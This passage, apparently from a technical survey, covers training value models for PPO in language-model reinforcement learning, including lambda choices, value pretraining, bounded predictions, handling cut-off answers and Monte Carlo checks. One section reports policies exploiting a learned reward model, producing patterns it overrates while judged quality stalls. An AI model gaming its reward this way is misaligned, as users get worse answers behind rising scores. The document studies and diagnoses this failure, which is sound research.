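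The better start did not produce a better policy. In one comparison, the value model was a small trained adapter on the new reward model. A language model acting as judge preferred the resulting policy's replies 33.7 percent of the time and the baseline's 34.3 percent, with the rest ties or inconsistent verdicts. Using one frozen network for both the reward and value models did reduce peak memory by 27 percent and step time by 19 percent. A poor start thus seems to do little harm in preference training, although it was very damaging in ByteDance's long maths runs.

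### Predicting the final reward or the next prediction

During joint training, the value model needs a target for every prefix. Standard PPO builds it from the same GAE estimate that trains the policy:

$$\hat G_t^{\lambda} = \hat V(s_t) + \hat A_t$$

At $\lambda = 1$, this target equals the observed return. Below 1, it mixes in the value model's own predictions at later tokens, and the final reward has less weight at tokens further from the end, as it does in the advantage.

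For example, suppose a value model predicts 0.5 throughout a 1,000-token answer that earns a reward of 1. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the target for the first token is still 0.5 to many decimal places, so the value model learns nothing from the success at that token. Only about the last 20 to 60 tokens get a noticeably higher target. Later updates can carry information about the reward further back, but only gradually, and only if the predictions near the end have become accurate. At $\lambda = 1$, the first token's target is 1 from the first update.

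Using the observed final reward as the target makes training noisy. If the true value is 0.5 and each reward is 0 or 1, every target is off by 0.5. Regression still works fairly well because the prediction that minimises squared error is the average of the targets, however scattered they are. Targets that contain predictions have the further drawback that they shift whenever the value model changes. This is the argument for using separate lambdas in VC-PPO, which Yuan and colleagues call decoupled GAE. The value model can learn from noisy targets at $\lambda = 1$, while the policy gradient benefits from a lower $\lambda$.

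Their main comparison used a context of 8,000 tokens:

| Method | AIME, single attempt | AIME, any of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5.6 | 36.7 |
| PPO with pretraining, no separate lambdas | 29.4 | 66.7 |
| PPO with pretraining and separate lambdas | 41.9 | 76.6 |
| GRPO | 35.8 | 63.0 |

A second experiment kept the value model at $\lambda = 1$ and varied only the policy's setting:

| Benchmark | Policy λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 0.99 | λ = 1 |
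|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, single attempt | 34.3 | 41.3 | 41.9 | 29.4 |
| AIME, any of 32 attempts | 70.0 | 73.3 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| GPQA | 48.1 | 48.7 | 48.3 | 46.9 |
| Codeforces | 11.7 | 12.8 | 11.4 | 8.4 |

The run without separate lambdas has the same AIME scores as the last column here, and the same GPQA score of 46.9, so it probably used $\lambda = 1$ for both networks. In that case, the increase from 29.4 to 41.9 would reflect only a lower $\lambda$ for the policy, since the value model's target didn't change. The increase from 5.6 to 29.4 would reflect both pretraining and the change in $\lambda$ from 0.95 to 1, and that change alone removes the bias toward stopping early. Yuan and colleagues report no run with separate lambdas but without pretraining, so we can't tell from these tables how much pretraining contributed on its own.

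The policy results suggest that the pretrained value model was informative, because the policy learned better at $\lambda = 0.99$ than at $\lambda = 1$, even though at $\lambda = 0.99$ the final reward directly reaches only the last few hundred tokens of a long answer. However, *Start Classifying* found $\lambda = 1$ best for the policy in its maths runs, where answers had at most 3,072 tokens.

With a 16,000-token context, the full method scored 48.8 on AIME and GRPO scored 38.9. The two were within 0.6 points on GPQA and Codeforces, so the advantage appeared only in mathematics, the subject of most of the training data.

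### What VAPO added and what its ablations showed

*VAPO*, published a month after VC-PPO, kept that paper's pretraining and separate lambdas and added five other changes. It trained Qwen2.5 32B without first fine-tuning it on example answers. The table shows how the AIME 2024 score changed when the researchers removed one component at a time.

| Component removed | What the component does | AIME 2024 |
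|---|---|---|
| None | | 60 |
| Value pretraining | Trains the value model before the policy moves | 11 |
| Separate lambdas | Fits the value model to the observed reward | 33 |
| Length-adaptive lambda | Raises the policy's λ for longer answers | 45 |
| Higher upper clip | Lets probabilities rise by 28 percent per batch instead of 20 | 46 |
| Token-level loss | Weights all tokens equally, so long answers count for more | 53 |
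| Imitation loss | Trains directly on correct sampled answers | 54 |
| Group sampling | Samples 512 prompts 16 times each, not 8,192 prompts once | 55 |

The two largest drops come from removing the value model's pretraining and removing separate lambdas. These results also fill gaps left by VC-PPO. Removing only pretraining brought back the collapse into short answers, even though the value model was still trained to fit the observed reward. *VAPO* attributes the drop without separate lambdas to the fading of the final reward, which implies that the shared $\lambda$ was below 1. If so, the fall from 60 to 33 is better evidence for the $\lambda = 1$ value target than anything in VC-PPO.

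The drops add up to 123 points, but the full recipe scores only 55 points above plain PPO, which scores 5. The components must therefore depend on one another, so the 49-point drop from removing pretraining doesn't mean that pretraining would add 49 points to a different recipe. The *VAPO* policy used heavy bootstrapping, which makes it unusually dependent on accurate predictions.

The same base model scored 50 points with DAPO, which has no value model, and *VAPO* matched that score in 60 percent as many update steps. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the value model, because *VAPO* also adds an imitation loss, but *VAPO* still scored 54 without that loss.

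All these results come from tasks with automatically checked answers. Preference experiments such as those of Ahmadian and colleagues did not use separate lambdas for the policy and value model. There is also less reason to do so when replies are short, because the final reward fades less over fewer tokens.

### Squared error or a distribution over bins

Value models usually output one number and train on its squared error. *Start Classifying* tested an alternative in which the value model divides the possible range into bins and predicts a probability for each. The prediction that PPO uses is the average of the bin centres $z_i$, weighted by these probabilities:

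$$\hat V(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(s)\, z_i$$

The method, HL-Gauss, spreads each target $y$ over nearby bins. The target probability $q_i$ is the share of a narrow normal distribution centred on $y$ that falls in bin $i$, and the loss is the cross-entropy $-\sum_i q_i \log p_i$. For rewards of 0 or 1, the design uses 101 bins from −0.1 to 1.1, each about 0.012 wide, and a standard deviation of 0.009. About half the probability falls in the nearest bin and most of the rest in the two beside it. The range extends past 0 and 1 to avoid cutting off half of the distribution around each reward. The policy update stays the same, and the extra outputs add almost no computation.

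Both losses have essentially the same ideal solution, the probability of success, so any benefit must come from how training approaches it. With one output, the error for a given prefix can push the network's last hidden layer in only one direction or its opposite, while 101 outputs let it push in many directions. *Start Classifying* treats this as a partial explanation at most, since some versions with many outputs did no better than squared error.

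The main experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model and averaged its results over five competition sets.

| Value loss | Average accuracy | Solved in at least one of 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 15.88 | 38.48 |
| Two bins, success or failure | 15.50 | 45.67 |
| 101 bins, all weight on the nearest | 14.86 | 43.55 |
| 101 bins, weight split between the nearest two | 17.55 | 45.00 |
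| 101 bins, HL-Gauss | 18.74 | 48.06 |

The smaller differences in score call for caution. These runs used $\lambda = 1$ and rewards of 0 or 1, so every target was exactly 0 or 1. With the published bins, the version that splits the weight puts about 92 percent on the nearest bin and 8 percent on the next. Its targets are almost the same as those of the version that puts everything on the nearest bin, yet their scores differ by 2.7 points. Chance variation between runs could explain much of that gap, and the gain of HL-Gauss over squared error is only slightly larger, at 2.9 points. The width of the bell curve also affects the result, since a standard deviation of two bins lowered the average to 16.48.

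HL-Gauss beat squared error in every setting tested, which is the stronger argument for using it. The gains were 1.9 points with a 4-billion-parameter model, 1.7 on maths with a code tool, and 2.2 on questions that required web-style search.

The HL-Gauss model's predictions were also closer to success rates estimated from 256 sampled continuations, with an 18 percent lower calibration error. The squared-error model was too optimistic about prefixes that usually led to failure. On AIME 2024 problems with both correct and wrong answers, its average advantage was +0.23 for correct answers and −0.60 for wrong ones. If its predictions were unbiased, advantages would average to zero over all answers, but with these values that would require 72 percent of the answers to be correct. HL-Gauss gave +0.46 and −0.47, and *Start Classifying* counts this symmetry as a benefit.

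But symmetry is a questionable goal, because the right balance depends on how often the policy succeeds. At $\lambda = 1$, the average predictions can also be calculated from the advantages. They were 0.77 for correct answers and 0.60 for wrong ones under squared error, and 0.54 and 0.47 under HL-Gauss. The overall level of the predictions was more accurate under HL-Gauss, but the averages for correct and wrong answers were closer together.

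This study did not use a preference reward model. Applying bins to one poses a practical problem because the trainer must choose the range in advance, while preference scores have no fixed limits. The 6.9-billion-parameter reward models of Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues gave validation summaries scores from about −3 to 12, and training pushes the policy toward higher scores. A range too narrow would cap the predictions, and one much too wide would make the bins coarse.

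### Value clipping and learning rates

Many PPO implementations also limit how far a prediction can move on one batch. If $\hat V_{\text{old}}$ is the prediction before training on the batch, the loss for a target $G$ is

$$\max\Big\{(\hat V - G)^2,\ \big(\hat V_{\text{old}} + \text{clip}(\hat V - \hat V_{\text{old}},\,-0.2,\,0.2) - G\big)^2\Big\}$$

Suppose the old prediction is 0.3 and the target is 1. The loss falls as the prediction rises to 0.5 and is flat beyond that, so this token no longer raises the prediction. If the prediction has drifted down to 0.05, the unclipped error is larger than the clipped one, so its gradient still moves the prediction back up.

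Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues used this limit of 0.2 with preference rewards, in a setup that closely followed Stiennon and colleagues. Bai and colleagues used it with 0-or-1 rewards. The limit is a fifth of the full range of a 0-or-1 reward, but only about a tenth of the standard deviation of the scores from the 6.9-billion-parameter reward models.

Clipping can therefore make a value model slower to recover from poor starting weights. In the summary quoted earlier, the output at the first token was −4.87 and the final score was 0.65. A value model starting from those weights would need about 28 batches to close that gap at 0.2 per batch. That is a small part of a run of nearly 2,000 batches, like the one in the 2024 study, but more than a quarter of a run of 100.

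The 2024 recipe used one learning rate, $3 \times 10^{-6}$, for the policy, the value model and the earlier training stages. The researchers did not search for the best rate because they wanted a simple setup that others could reproduce. They also multiplied the value loss by 0.1, which matters little for a separate value network because the Adam optimizer largely cancels changes in the scale of the loss.

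VC-PPO and *VAPO* lowered the policy's learning rate to $1 \times 10^{-6}$ and set the value model's to $2 \times 10^{-6}$, so that the value model could keep up with the changing policy. *Start Classifying* used the same two rates. Hou and colleagues used a higher rate for the value model, $5 \times 10^{-6}$, and updated it twice for every policy update.

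## Keeping PPO stable while policy and value model train together

A pretrained value model is accurate only for the policy that generated its training answers. Once joint training starts, every policy update changes the true values, and the value model must relearn them from a few new answers. Until it catches up, its errors affect the advantages, which determine the next policy update. Hou and colleagues call this interdependence the main source of instability when training uses one answer per prompt.

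### How errors feed back

Suppose the policy has improved and now solves a problem 55 percent of the time, but the value model still predicts 0.40. At $\lambda = 1$ this lag does little harm, because it leaves the average gradient unchanged and raises the mean square of the advantage at the first token only from about 0.25 to 0.27. A prediction of 3, which is far outside the reward's range of 0 to 1, would raise it to 6.25, about 25 times what an accurate prediction would give.

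When $\lambda < 1$, the value model's errors at later states also change the direction of the policy update. If the value model overrates a certain kind of text, the policy writes more of it. Those answers then earn lower rewards than predicted, and training the value model on them lowers its predictions. The run recovers if this correction happens quickly. If the policy changes faster than the value model can correct itself, it produces prefixes unlike any the value model has trained on, where the predictions are probably even less accurate.

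The training curves rarely show where such a failure began. Reward falls, the value loss jumps and explained variance drops whether the value model failed first or the policy collapsed for some other reason, because a collapsing policy also makes the value model's predictions out of date. Finding the cause requires changing one component at a time.

### A task that PPO should be able to learn

Qi and colleagues did this with the 1,460 solvable maths problems mentioned earlier, where a failure points to the training method rather than the model's ability. Each run lasted 1,500 iterations, with 1,024 sampled answers and four updates per iteration. The value model's learning rate was ten times the policy's. They didn't warm up the value model because warm-up didn't help on such a small dataset.

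The first change, which stopped PPO's collapse at $\lambda = 1$, was to the clipping rule. PPO limits the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token with probability 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012, while one with probability 0.8 can fall to 0.64, which shifts 16 percent of the probability to other tokens. The replacement, divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), limits the absolute change instead:

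$$|\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)| \le \varepsilon$$

As in PPO, the objective stops rewarding movement beyond the limit but does not strictly prevent it.

Training was still unstable at $\lambda = 0.99$, a setting that lets value errors into the policy update, so Qi and colleagues used it to stress-test the next changes.

**Bounded predictions.** The value model's last layer was linear, so it could output any number, and it did predict values well outside the range from 0 to 1. The fix passes the raw output $z$ through a curve that stays within the reward range:

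$$\hat V = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arctan z\right)$$

The extreme values disappeared and the training reward approached 1. But the curve is very flat near its ends, so a confident mistake may take a long time to correct. At a prediction of 0.99, a small change in $z$ moves the prediction only about a thousandth as much as at 0.5.

**Observed rewards as value targets.** The value model was still learning from targets computed at $\lambda = 0.99$, which include its own earlier predictions. Because it was largely fitting its own output, explained variance against those targets quickly approached 1 even though the policy remained unstable. Switching the value target to the final reward, as VC-PPO does, made training steadier and faster.

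**Unnormalised advantages.** Many PPO implementations subtract the batch average from every advantage and divide by the batch's standard deviation. As the policy approaches full reward, true advantages shrink toward zero, and the updates should shrink with them. Dividing by a shrinking standard deviation keeps the updates from shrinking and magnifies the remaining estimation noise. For example, if a batch has an average advantage of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a token's advantage of +0.01 becomes −0.2.

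Qi and colleagues object to both the larger scale and the reversed sign. The sign reversal is probably the smaller problem. Subtracting the same number from every advantage acts like a baseline and barely changes the average gradient, although the sign determines which clipping limit applies. The effect of the scale also depends on the optimizer, since Adam partly compensates for gradients that shrink slowly. In the experiment, removing normalisation left the training reward about the same, but accuracy on the held-out AIME 2025 problems fell less.

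### Larger tests of the same recipe

The full recipe, best practice critic optimization (BPCO), combines these changes with the length-adaptive $\lambda$ described earlier. Qi and colleagues compared it with two baselines. The first used a value model with DPPO, observed rewards as value targets and the length-adaptive $\lambda$, and lacked only BPCO's bounded output and unnormalised advantages. The second used group averages over 16 answers per prompt, with the same total number of answers per iteration.

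On about 40,300 maths problems, with answers of up to 24,000 tokens, BPCO beat both baselines in training reward and AIME 2025 accuracy. The next experiments were on two mixture-of-experts models, each of which uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. With one model, the value-model baseline stopped improving on AIME after the first 100 steps, while BPCO kept improving and also beat the group baseline. With the other, BPCO and the group baseline performed about equally well.

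On the larger dataset, removing the bounded output slowed learning and lowered AIME accuracy. Restoring normalisation made only a modest difference, probably because the policy was still far from full reward. The evidence for bounded predictions is therefore stronger than the evidence against normalisation.

Qi and colleagues also gave the value model the reference answer, which the policy never receives. On the small dataset, this sped up learning but made AIME accuracy peak and decline earlier. On the larger dataset, it sped up training and improved AIME accuracy.

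In an experiment closer to RLHF, a language model scored answers to open-ended prompts against a written list of criteria for each prompt. BPCO learned faster than both baselines, though the group baseline eventually caught up. Giving the value model the criteria raised its explained variance but didn't improve the policy.

The paper lists four limitations. It tested only maths and criteria-based rewards, and the method needs a known reward range. The versions that give the value model extra information need access to what the evaluator uses. The comparisons match the number of answers but don't count the value model's computation and memory. The range requirement matters most for preference training, because reward-model scores have no fixed bounds. A per-token KL penalty can also push the return outside the range of the final score.

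### Answers cut off at the length limit

Long answers sometimes hit the length limit before they finish. Their rewards are a poor measure of reasoning quality, so many trainers exclude these answers from the policy update. *EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) shows that also excluding them from value training in PPO changes what the policy is trained to do.

If $C$ is the event that an answer finishes, a value model trained only on finished answers learns $\mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$, their average reward. Treating the whole answer $y$ as one action, the average policy update is then

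$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - \mathbb{E}[R \mid C])\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, C\big] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$$

This follows from differentiating $\mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$, a fraction whose denominator is the probability of finishing. The policy therefore learns to do well on the answers it finishes but has no direct incentive to finish.

For example, suppose a policy chooses equally often between two approaches and a cut-off answer earns 0.

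| Approach | Chance of finishing | Average reward if finished | Average reward overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 95% | 0.5 | 0.475 |
| Long | 20% | 0.8 | 0.16 |

The short approach is about three times as good overall. A value model trained only on finished answers predicts 0.55, so finished short answers get an average advantage of −0.05 and finished long ones get +0.25. Training therefore shifts the policy toward the long approach. A value model trained on all answers predicts 0.32, which raises the advantages to +0.18 for finished short answers and +0.48 for finished long ones. The long answers' advantage is still larger, but short answers finish almost five times as often, so the combined update favors the short approach.

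Zhou and colleagues saw this pattern with a 9-billion-parameter model trained on open-ended programming tasks with a limit of 32,768 tokens. Tests gave each solution a graded score. When they excluded cut-off answers from training both the policy and the value model, the average reward of finished answers rose while the share of cut-off answers approached 100 percent. When they excluded none, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Excluding them only from the policy update worked best, although the reward still dropped sharply near step 160.

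Excluding cut-off answers from training is only a partial fix, because the policy is then never directly penalized for them. Suppose one approach finishes 80 percent of its answers, with an average reward of 0.5 on those, and another finishes 50 percent, with an average of 0.8. Both average 0.4 overall if cut-off answers count as zero, but the update favors the second. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this bias and show that it vanishes as cut-off answers become rare.

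### Noisy prompts that dominate value training

Keeping cut-off answers adds noise to the value model's targets, and some prompts are much noisier than others. For a linear output layer with weights $W$ and input $h$, the average squared gradient of the value loss at a given state is

$$\|h\|^2\Big[\big(\hat V(s) - V(s)\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(R \mid s)\Big]$$

Better predictions shrink the first term in the brackets but not the second. With a perfect value model and a 0-or-1 reward, a prompt that the policy solves half the time still contributes about five times as much to the squared gradient as one it solves 95 percent of the time, and all of that contribution is noise. Graded scores can produce larger differences, because some programming problems allow only small gains and others very large ones.

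Zhou and colleagues checked this by computing the value gradient of 512 answers at each of three points in training. Prompts with more variable rewards tended to produce larger gradients, and the pattern was stronger later, when the value model was more accurate. A similar but less regular trend appeared in maths.

Their method, EasyPPO, makes two changes to value training besides keeping the cut-off answers:

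- It divides each prompt's value loss by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group of 16 or 32 answers. A minimum standard deviation keeps prompts whose answers all earn the same reward from getting an enormous weight.
- It splits each batch into four parts for value training. Because trainers usually limit the gradient norm, one extreme answer can weaken the update for the whole batch. After the split, it affects only a quarter of the answers.

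The second change, splitting the batch, depends on the first, weighting the prompts. Without weighting, the split turned a temporary drop in performance into a lasting collapse, because smaller parts average out less noise. Training was stable once the prompts were weighted, whether or not the batch was split.

Measuring the noise on the same answers that train the value model introduces a small bias, as Zhou and colleagues note. Suppose a policy solves a problem 5 percent of the time. All 16 answers in a group will fail 44 percent of the time, and those groups get about twice the weight of groups with one success. With the published minimum for 0-or-1 rewards, the value model would learn a success rate of about 3 percent instead of 5. The method also needs several answers per prompt, so it loses one practical advantage of a value model.

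The table shows each method's best validation score on a scale from 0 to 100. Search-R1 is a set of question-answering tasks that require several searches.

| Method | Programming | AIME 2024 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 | 64.1 | 39.5 |
| PPO, cut-off answers excluded from policy update | 13.9 | 60.7 | 41.7 |
| PPO with HL-Gauss value loss | 10.4 | 63.1 | 42.3 |
| *VAPO*, without its imitation loss | 5.6 | 54.9 | 40.4 |
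| EasyPPO | 14.8 | 65.5 | 43.2 |

EasyPPO's gains over the next best method are only 0.9 to 1.5 points, and each score comes from a single run. The results on stability are more convincing. EasyPPO was the only method that did not collapse on any task. In three further comparisons on the programming task with different starting weights for the value model, no EasyPPO run collapsed, but collapse occurred in two of the three runs that only excluded cut-off answers from the policy update.

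HL-Gauss, the loss that spreads predictions over bins, beat squared error in every test in *Start Classifying*, but in these experiments it did worse than plain PPO on two of three tasks.

None of these tasks used a preference reward model. The noise argument should still apply to such models, since their scores are continuous and can vary more on some prompts than on others.

### Training the value model faster than the policy

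Letting the value model learn faster also weakens the feedback loop. Hou and colleagues did this in single-rollout asynchronous optimization (SAO), which samples one answer per prompt and trains on each answer soon after it finishes. Generation continues while the weights change, so parts of the same answer may come from different versions of the policy. SAO therefore ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since it was sampled. In the maths runs, it ignored tokens whose new probability was below 0.7 times or above 6 times the old one.

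Updating the value model twice for every policy update raises its computation from about $8N$ to $14N$ per token, by the earlier cost estimate. Explained variance became clearly higher than with a single update, but only after about 400 steps.

Hou and colleagues also found that the value model's gradients were much larger than the policy's, and traced most of the difference to the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. They froze these layers and trained the rest. The gradient norm became smaller and smoother, though part of the reduction occurred only because frozen layers no longer count toward the norm.

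The table shows accuracy on two sets of competition problems, with a 30-billion-parameter model that could run Python code.

| Version | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| Full SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One value update per policy update | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| All value-model layers trained | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| *VAPO*, without SAO's token filter | 91.3 | 69.0 |
| Average of each prompt's last 8 rewards, no value model | 79.8 | 55.3 |

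The evidence for freezing attention is mixed. Freezing made a difference of 6.7 points on AIME, which has only 30 problems, and 0.3 points on BeyondAIME. The second value update helped on both sets. The *VAPO* run collapsed after about 90 steps, but it also lacked the token filter, so the collapse is weak evidence about its value model.

For agents, SAO also changes how it computes the advantage around text that the policy did not write, such as the output of a program. It compares the value prediction at the last token of one action with the one at the first token of the next, skipping the output in between. Giving all tokens in an action the same advantage scored 86 to 87 on AIME 2025 after 400 steps, compared with 90 for token-level advantages.

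A simulated writing task tested how quickly training adapts when the reward changes. A language model judged quality and style, and the preferred style changed twice during the run. With a value model, the reward recovered faster and reached a higher level than with a running average of the last 128 rewards.

Hou and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not hold for smaller models or for RLHF with shorter answers. SAO also depends on a well-pretrained value model. Bai and colleagues, who worked without one, delayed single-answer training until the value model passed a test or training reached step 150. To pass, the model's explained variance within groups, smoothed over recent steps, had to exceed 0.2, and the model had to rank correct answers above wrong ones more than 65 percent of the time. Both conditions had to hold for ten steps in a row.

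### Collapse under preference rewards

With a learned reward model, PPO can fail while the usual training metrics look good. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) documented this early on in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinese model trained to be helpful and harmless. The reward kept rising and the training losses converged, but human and GPT-4 judgements of the answers did not improve with the reward, because the policy had learned to produce patterns that the reward model overrated.

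Other measurements were more informative:

- The KL divergence from the starting model grew sharply.
- Answers became longer.
- Perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about its next token, fell as the policy settled into fixed patterns.
- The distribution of rewards developed a long tail of unusually high scores.

A more accurate value model would not have solved this problem. The true value is the expected reward-model score, so estimating it better can help the policy find the reward model's mistakes faster. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that limits on the policy mattered most. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.05 kept training stable for longer, while clipping rewards or advantages alone mostly delayed the failure.

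The study's final recipe, PPO-max, normalises and clips the reward-model scores using running statistics, adds the KL penalty, pretrains the value model and clips the value loss. Training was stable for 10,000 steps. Starting the value model from the reward model or from the fine-tuned language model gave similar results, and pretraining it mainly smoothed the early updates. The study focused on stability and did not examine how model size affects the results.

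Clipping the scores also gives them a known range, which could make BPCO's bounded output usable with a preference reward model, though none of these studies tried the combination. Any KL penalty would have to be kept out of the value target, for example by making it a separate term in the policy's loss.

Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *VRPO*, argue that the value model can protect the policy from a noisy reward model. They add an information bottleneck that compresses the value model's internal representation of the text and adds random noise to it, so that only features useful for predicting the return should survive. They also give the value model a frozen layer that predicts tokens, with extra losses on the tokens it is most uncertain about. These losses are meant to keep the value model sensitive to the meaning of the text.

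The method was tested on customer-service style dialogues, with a reward model trained on 36,000 labelled examples. GPT-4o gave the initial policy an average score of 85.9 on three measures of how well it completed the task.

| Training step | GRPO | PPO | PPO, same changes to reward model | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 83.6 | 88.2 | 85.5 | 88.1 |
| 100 | 48.1 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 88.1 |
| 150 | 39.1 | 52.4 | 55.5 | 85.3 |
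| 200 | 36.3 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 83.8 |
| Last | 36.2 | 40.1 | 47.7 | 83.8 |

PPO and GRPO answers grew much longer as performance fell, while VRPO's stayed at about 95 tokens. GRPO collapsed first even though it has no value model, so a faulty value model cannot be the only cause of collapse. VRPO prevented a collapse, but its best score was no higher than PPO's at step 50, so stopping PPO early would have worked at least as well. VRPO also finished below the starting model.

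Zhu and colleagues describe the value model as correcting noisy rewards, but in theory it can do so only to a limited extent. At $\lambda = 1$, the prediction is only a baseline, so it cannot remove a systematic error in the reward from the average gradient. Below 1, the predictions partly replace the observed reward, so a value model that fails to learn the reward model's preference for length could weaken the effect of that preference. This would bias the gradient in a helpful way, but the benefit would depend on which features the value model fails to learn. Testing several values of $\lambda$ could check this explanation.

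VRPO also did well when the reward came from a majority vote among the model's own answers, even though that vote is often wrong. With an 8-billion-parameter model, VRPO averaged 38.1 percent on seven maths and science benchmarks, while PPO and the starting model both averaged 34.6 percent.

### Diagnosing an unstable run

Several faults produce the same drop in reward, so each row of the table pairs a symptom with a check that helps identify its cause.

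| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward rises, then collapses even at λ = 1 | Clipping allows large shifts in common tokens | Absolute change in token probabilities per batch | Limit the absolute change, as DPPO does |
| Explained variance is below zero when policy updates begin | Untrained value model | Prediction error on fresh answers from the starting policy | Pretrain the value model, or use a group baseline at first |
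| Long reasoning answers shrink early in training | Predictions too low for unfinished text | Average prediction by position in the answer | Pretrain the value model and raise the policy's λ |
| Value predictions fall outside the possible rewards | Unbounded output layer | Highest and lowest prediction in each batch | Bound the output if the reward range is known |
| Explained variance is near 1 but reward is unstable | Value targets contain the model's own predictions | Explained variance against the final reward | Use λ = 1 for value targets |
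| Training reward is near its maximum but held-out accuracy falls | Overfitting, possibly worsened by normalised advantages | Standard deviation of advantages before normalisation | Stop normalising, raise λ or stop earlier |
| Finished answers improve while more answers are cut off | Value model trained only on finished answers | Share of cut-off answers and reward over all answers | Keep cut-off answers in value training |
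| Value gradients spike and explained variance swings | A few noisy prompts dominate the value loss | Gradient norm by prompt, grouped by spread of rewards | Weight prompts by noise, then split value batches |
| Explained variance declines as the policy improves | Value model lags behind the policy | Average prediction against average reward on new answers | Update the value model more often, or slow the policy |
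| Reward-model score, answer length and KL divergence rise together | Policy exploits the reward model | Human or independent judgements of sampled answers | Strengthen the KL penalty, use an earlier checkpoint or improve the reward model |

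## Checking value predictions against sampled continuations

A falling reward or a rising value loss shows that something is wrong with a run, but not whether the value model credits the right tokens. A language model can restart from any prefix, so the trainer can test this more directly by having the policy finish the answer many times from one prefix and averaging the rewards. This average, the Monte Carlo value, estimates the quantity the value model should predict.

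### How to run the test

1. Save the policy and the value model from the same training step.
2. Sample some answers and pick several prefixes from each, at the start of every reasoning step or at fixed fractions of the length.
3. From each prefix, sample $K$ continuations from the saved policy, with the same temperature and length limit as in training.
4. Score the finished answers and average the $K$ rewards.
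5. Compare these averages with the value model's predictions at the same prefixes.

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 19 prefixes of each of 64 answers to maths problems, one at every 5 percent of the answer's length. They sampled 128 continuations per prefix, then added 64 at a time until the 95 percent confidence interval was ±0.04 or narrower, or the total reached 256. The test therefore required between 156,000 and 311,000 continuations, compared with 512 answers in one of their training batches. A test of this size is practical at a few checkpoints but not at every training step.

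The Monte Carlo values may be too high for late prefixes of long answers. Each continuation could have 8,192 new tokens, but during training that was the limit for the whole answer, so these prefixes had more room to finish in the test than in training.

Li and colleagues also split the squared error of an answer's predictions into two parts. With bars for averages over the $m$ tested prefixes,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_t(\hat V_t - V_t)^2 = (\bar{\hat V}-\bar V)^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_t\big[(\hat V_t-\bar{\hat V})-(V_t-\bar V)\big]^2$$

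The first part is the error in the overall level, and the second is the error in how the predictions rise and fall, which determines whether the right steps get credit. In the four-step answer used earlier, the true values were 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4. A flat prediction of 0.55 matches their average, so all of its mean squared error, 0.0225, is in the second part.

Wang and colleagues test the rises and falls directly by comparing the change in Monte Carlo value between two fixed positions with the change in predicted value. At $\lambda = 1$, the change in predicted value equals the gap between the advantages at those positions. A match over the whole interval doesn't show that every token inside it has the right sign.

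### How many continuations a comparison needs

For a reward of 0 or 1 and a true success rate $p$, the standard error of a Monte Carlo value is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{K}}$$

With 256 continuations and a success rate of 0.5, the standard error of the estimated value is about 0.03. A step's advantage is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is about 0.044.

Detecting a true change of size $d$ with 80 percent probability at the usual 95 percent confidence level takes about $15.7\,p(1-p)/d^2$ continuations from each of the two prefixes.

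| True change in success rate | Continuations per prefix, rates near 0.5 | Rates near 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 98 | 35 |
| 0.10 | 390 | 140 |
| 0.05 | 1,570 | 560 |
| 0.02 | 9,800 | 3,500 |

With 256 continuations per prefix, the smallest reliably detectable change in value near 0.5 is about 0.12. Detecting the typical advantage of 0.016 calculated earlier for a token in a 1,000-token answer would take over 15,000 continuations per prefix. Tests therefore compare whole steps or longer segments rather than single tokens.

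An average over many prefixes needs far fewer continuations per prefix, because the sampling errors partly cancel. These errors also add a known amount, $p(1-p)/K$, to the mean squared error, which the tester can subtract. *ExTra* (2026) used only 16 continuations at each of 600 prefixes to test whether the policy's uncertainty about its next tokens indicates how promising a prefix is. Its main statistic is the correlation among prefixes of the same problem, because a correlation across all problems mostly reflects how hard each problem is.

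### Why explained variance can mislead

The same confusion affects explained variance, the usual measure of a value model's quality. Suppose the policy solves half the prompts 90 percent of the time and the other half 10 percent of the time. A value model that predicts 0.9 or 0.1 throughout each answer has an explained variance of 0.64, because the rewards have a variance of 0.25 and the predictions account for 0.16 of it. Yet at $\lambda = 1$ this model gives every token in an answer the same advantage, just as a group baseline does.

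The trend in explained variance within a run can still be informative. Across nine checkpoints of the value model in *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), explained variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's ability to rank successful attempts at a problem above failed ones.

A bootstrapped target can inflate explained variance much further, as Qi and colleagues found at $\lambda = 0.99$. Suppose half of all answers succeed, each answer is 1,000 tokens long, and a value model predicts the same value at every token of an answer. That value is drawn at random for each answer, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the target is almost exactly the model's own prediction for all but the last few dozen tokens. Explained variance is about 0.93 against these targets but −0.16 against the final rewards.

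Low explained variance can also be misleading. If the policy solves every prompt half the time, even a perfect prediction from the prompt alone has an explained variance of 0 against observed rewards, because the outcome depends on tokens that haven't been sampled yet.

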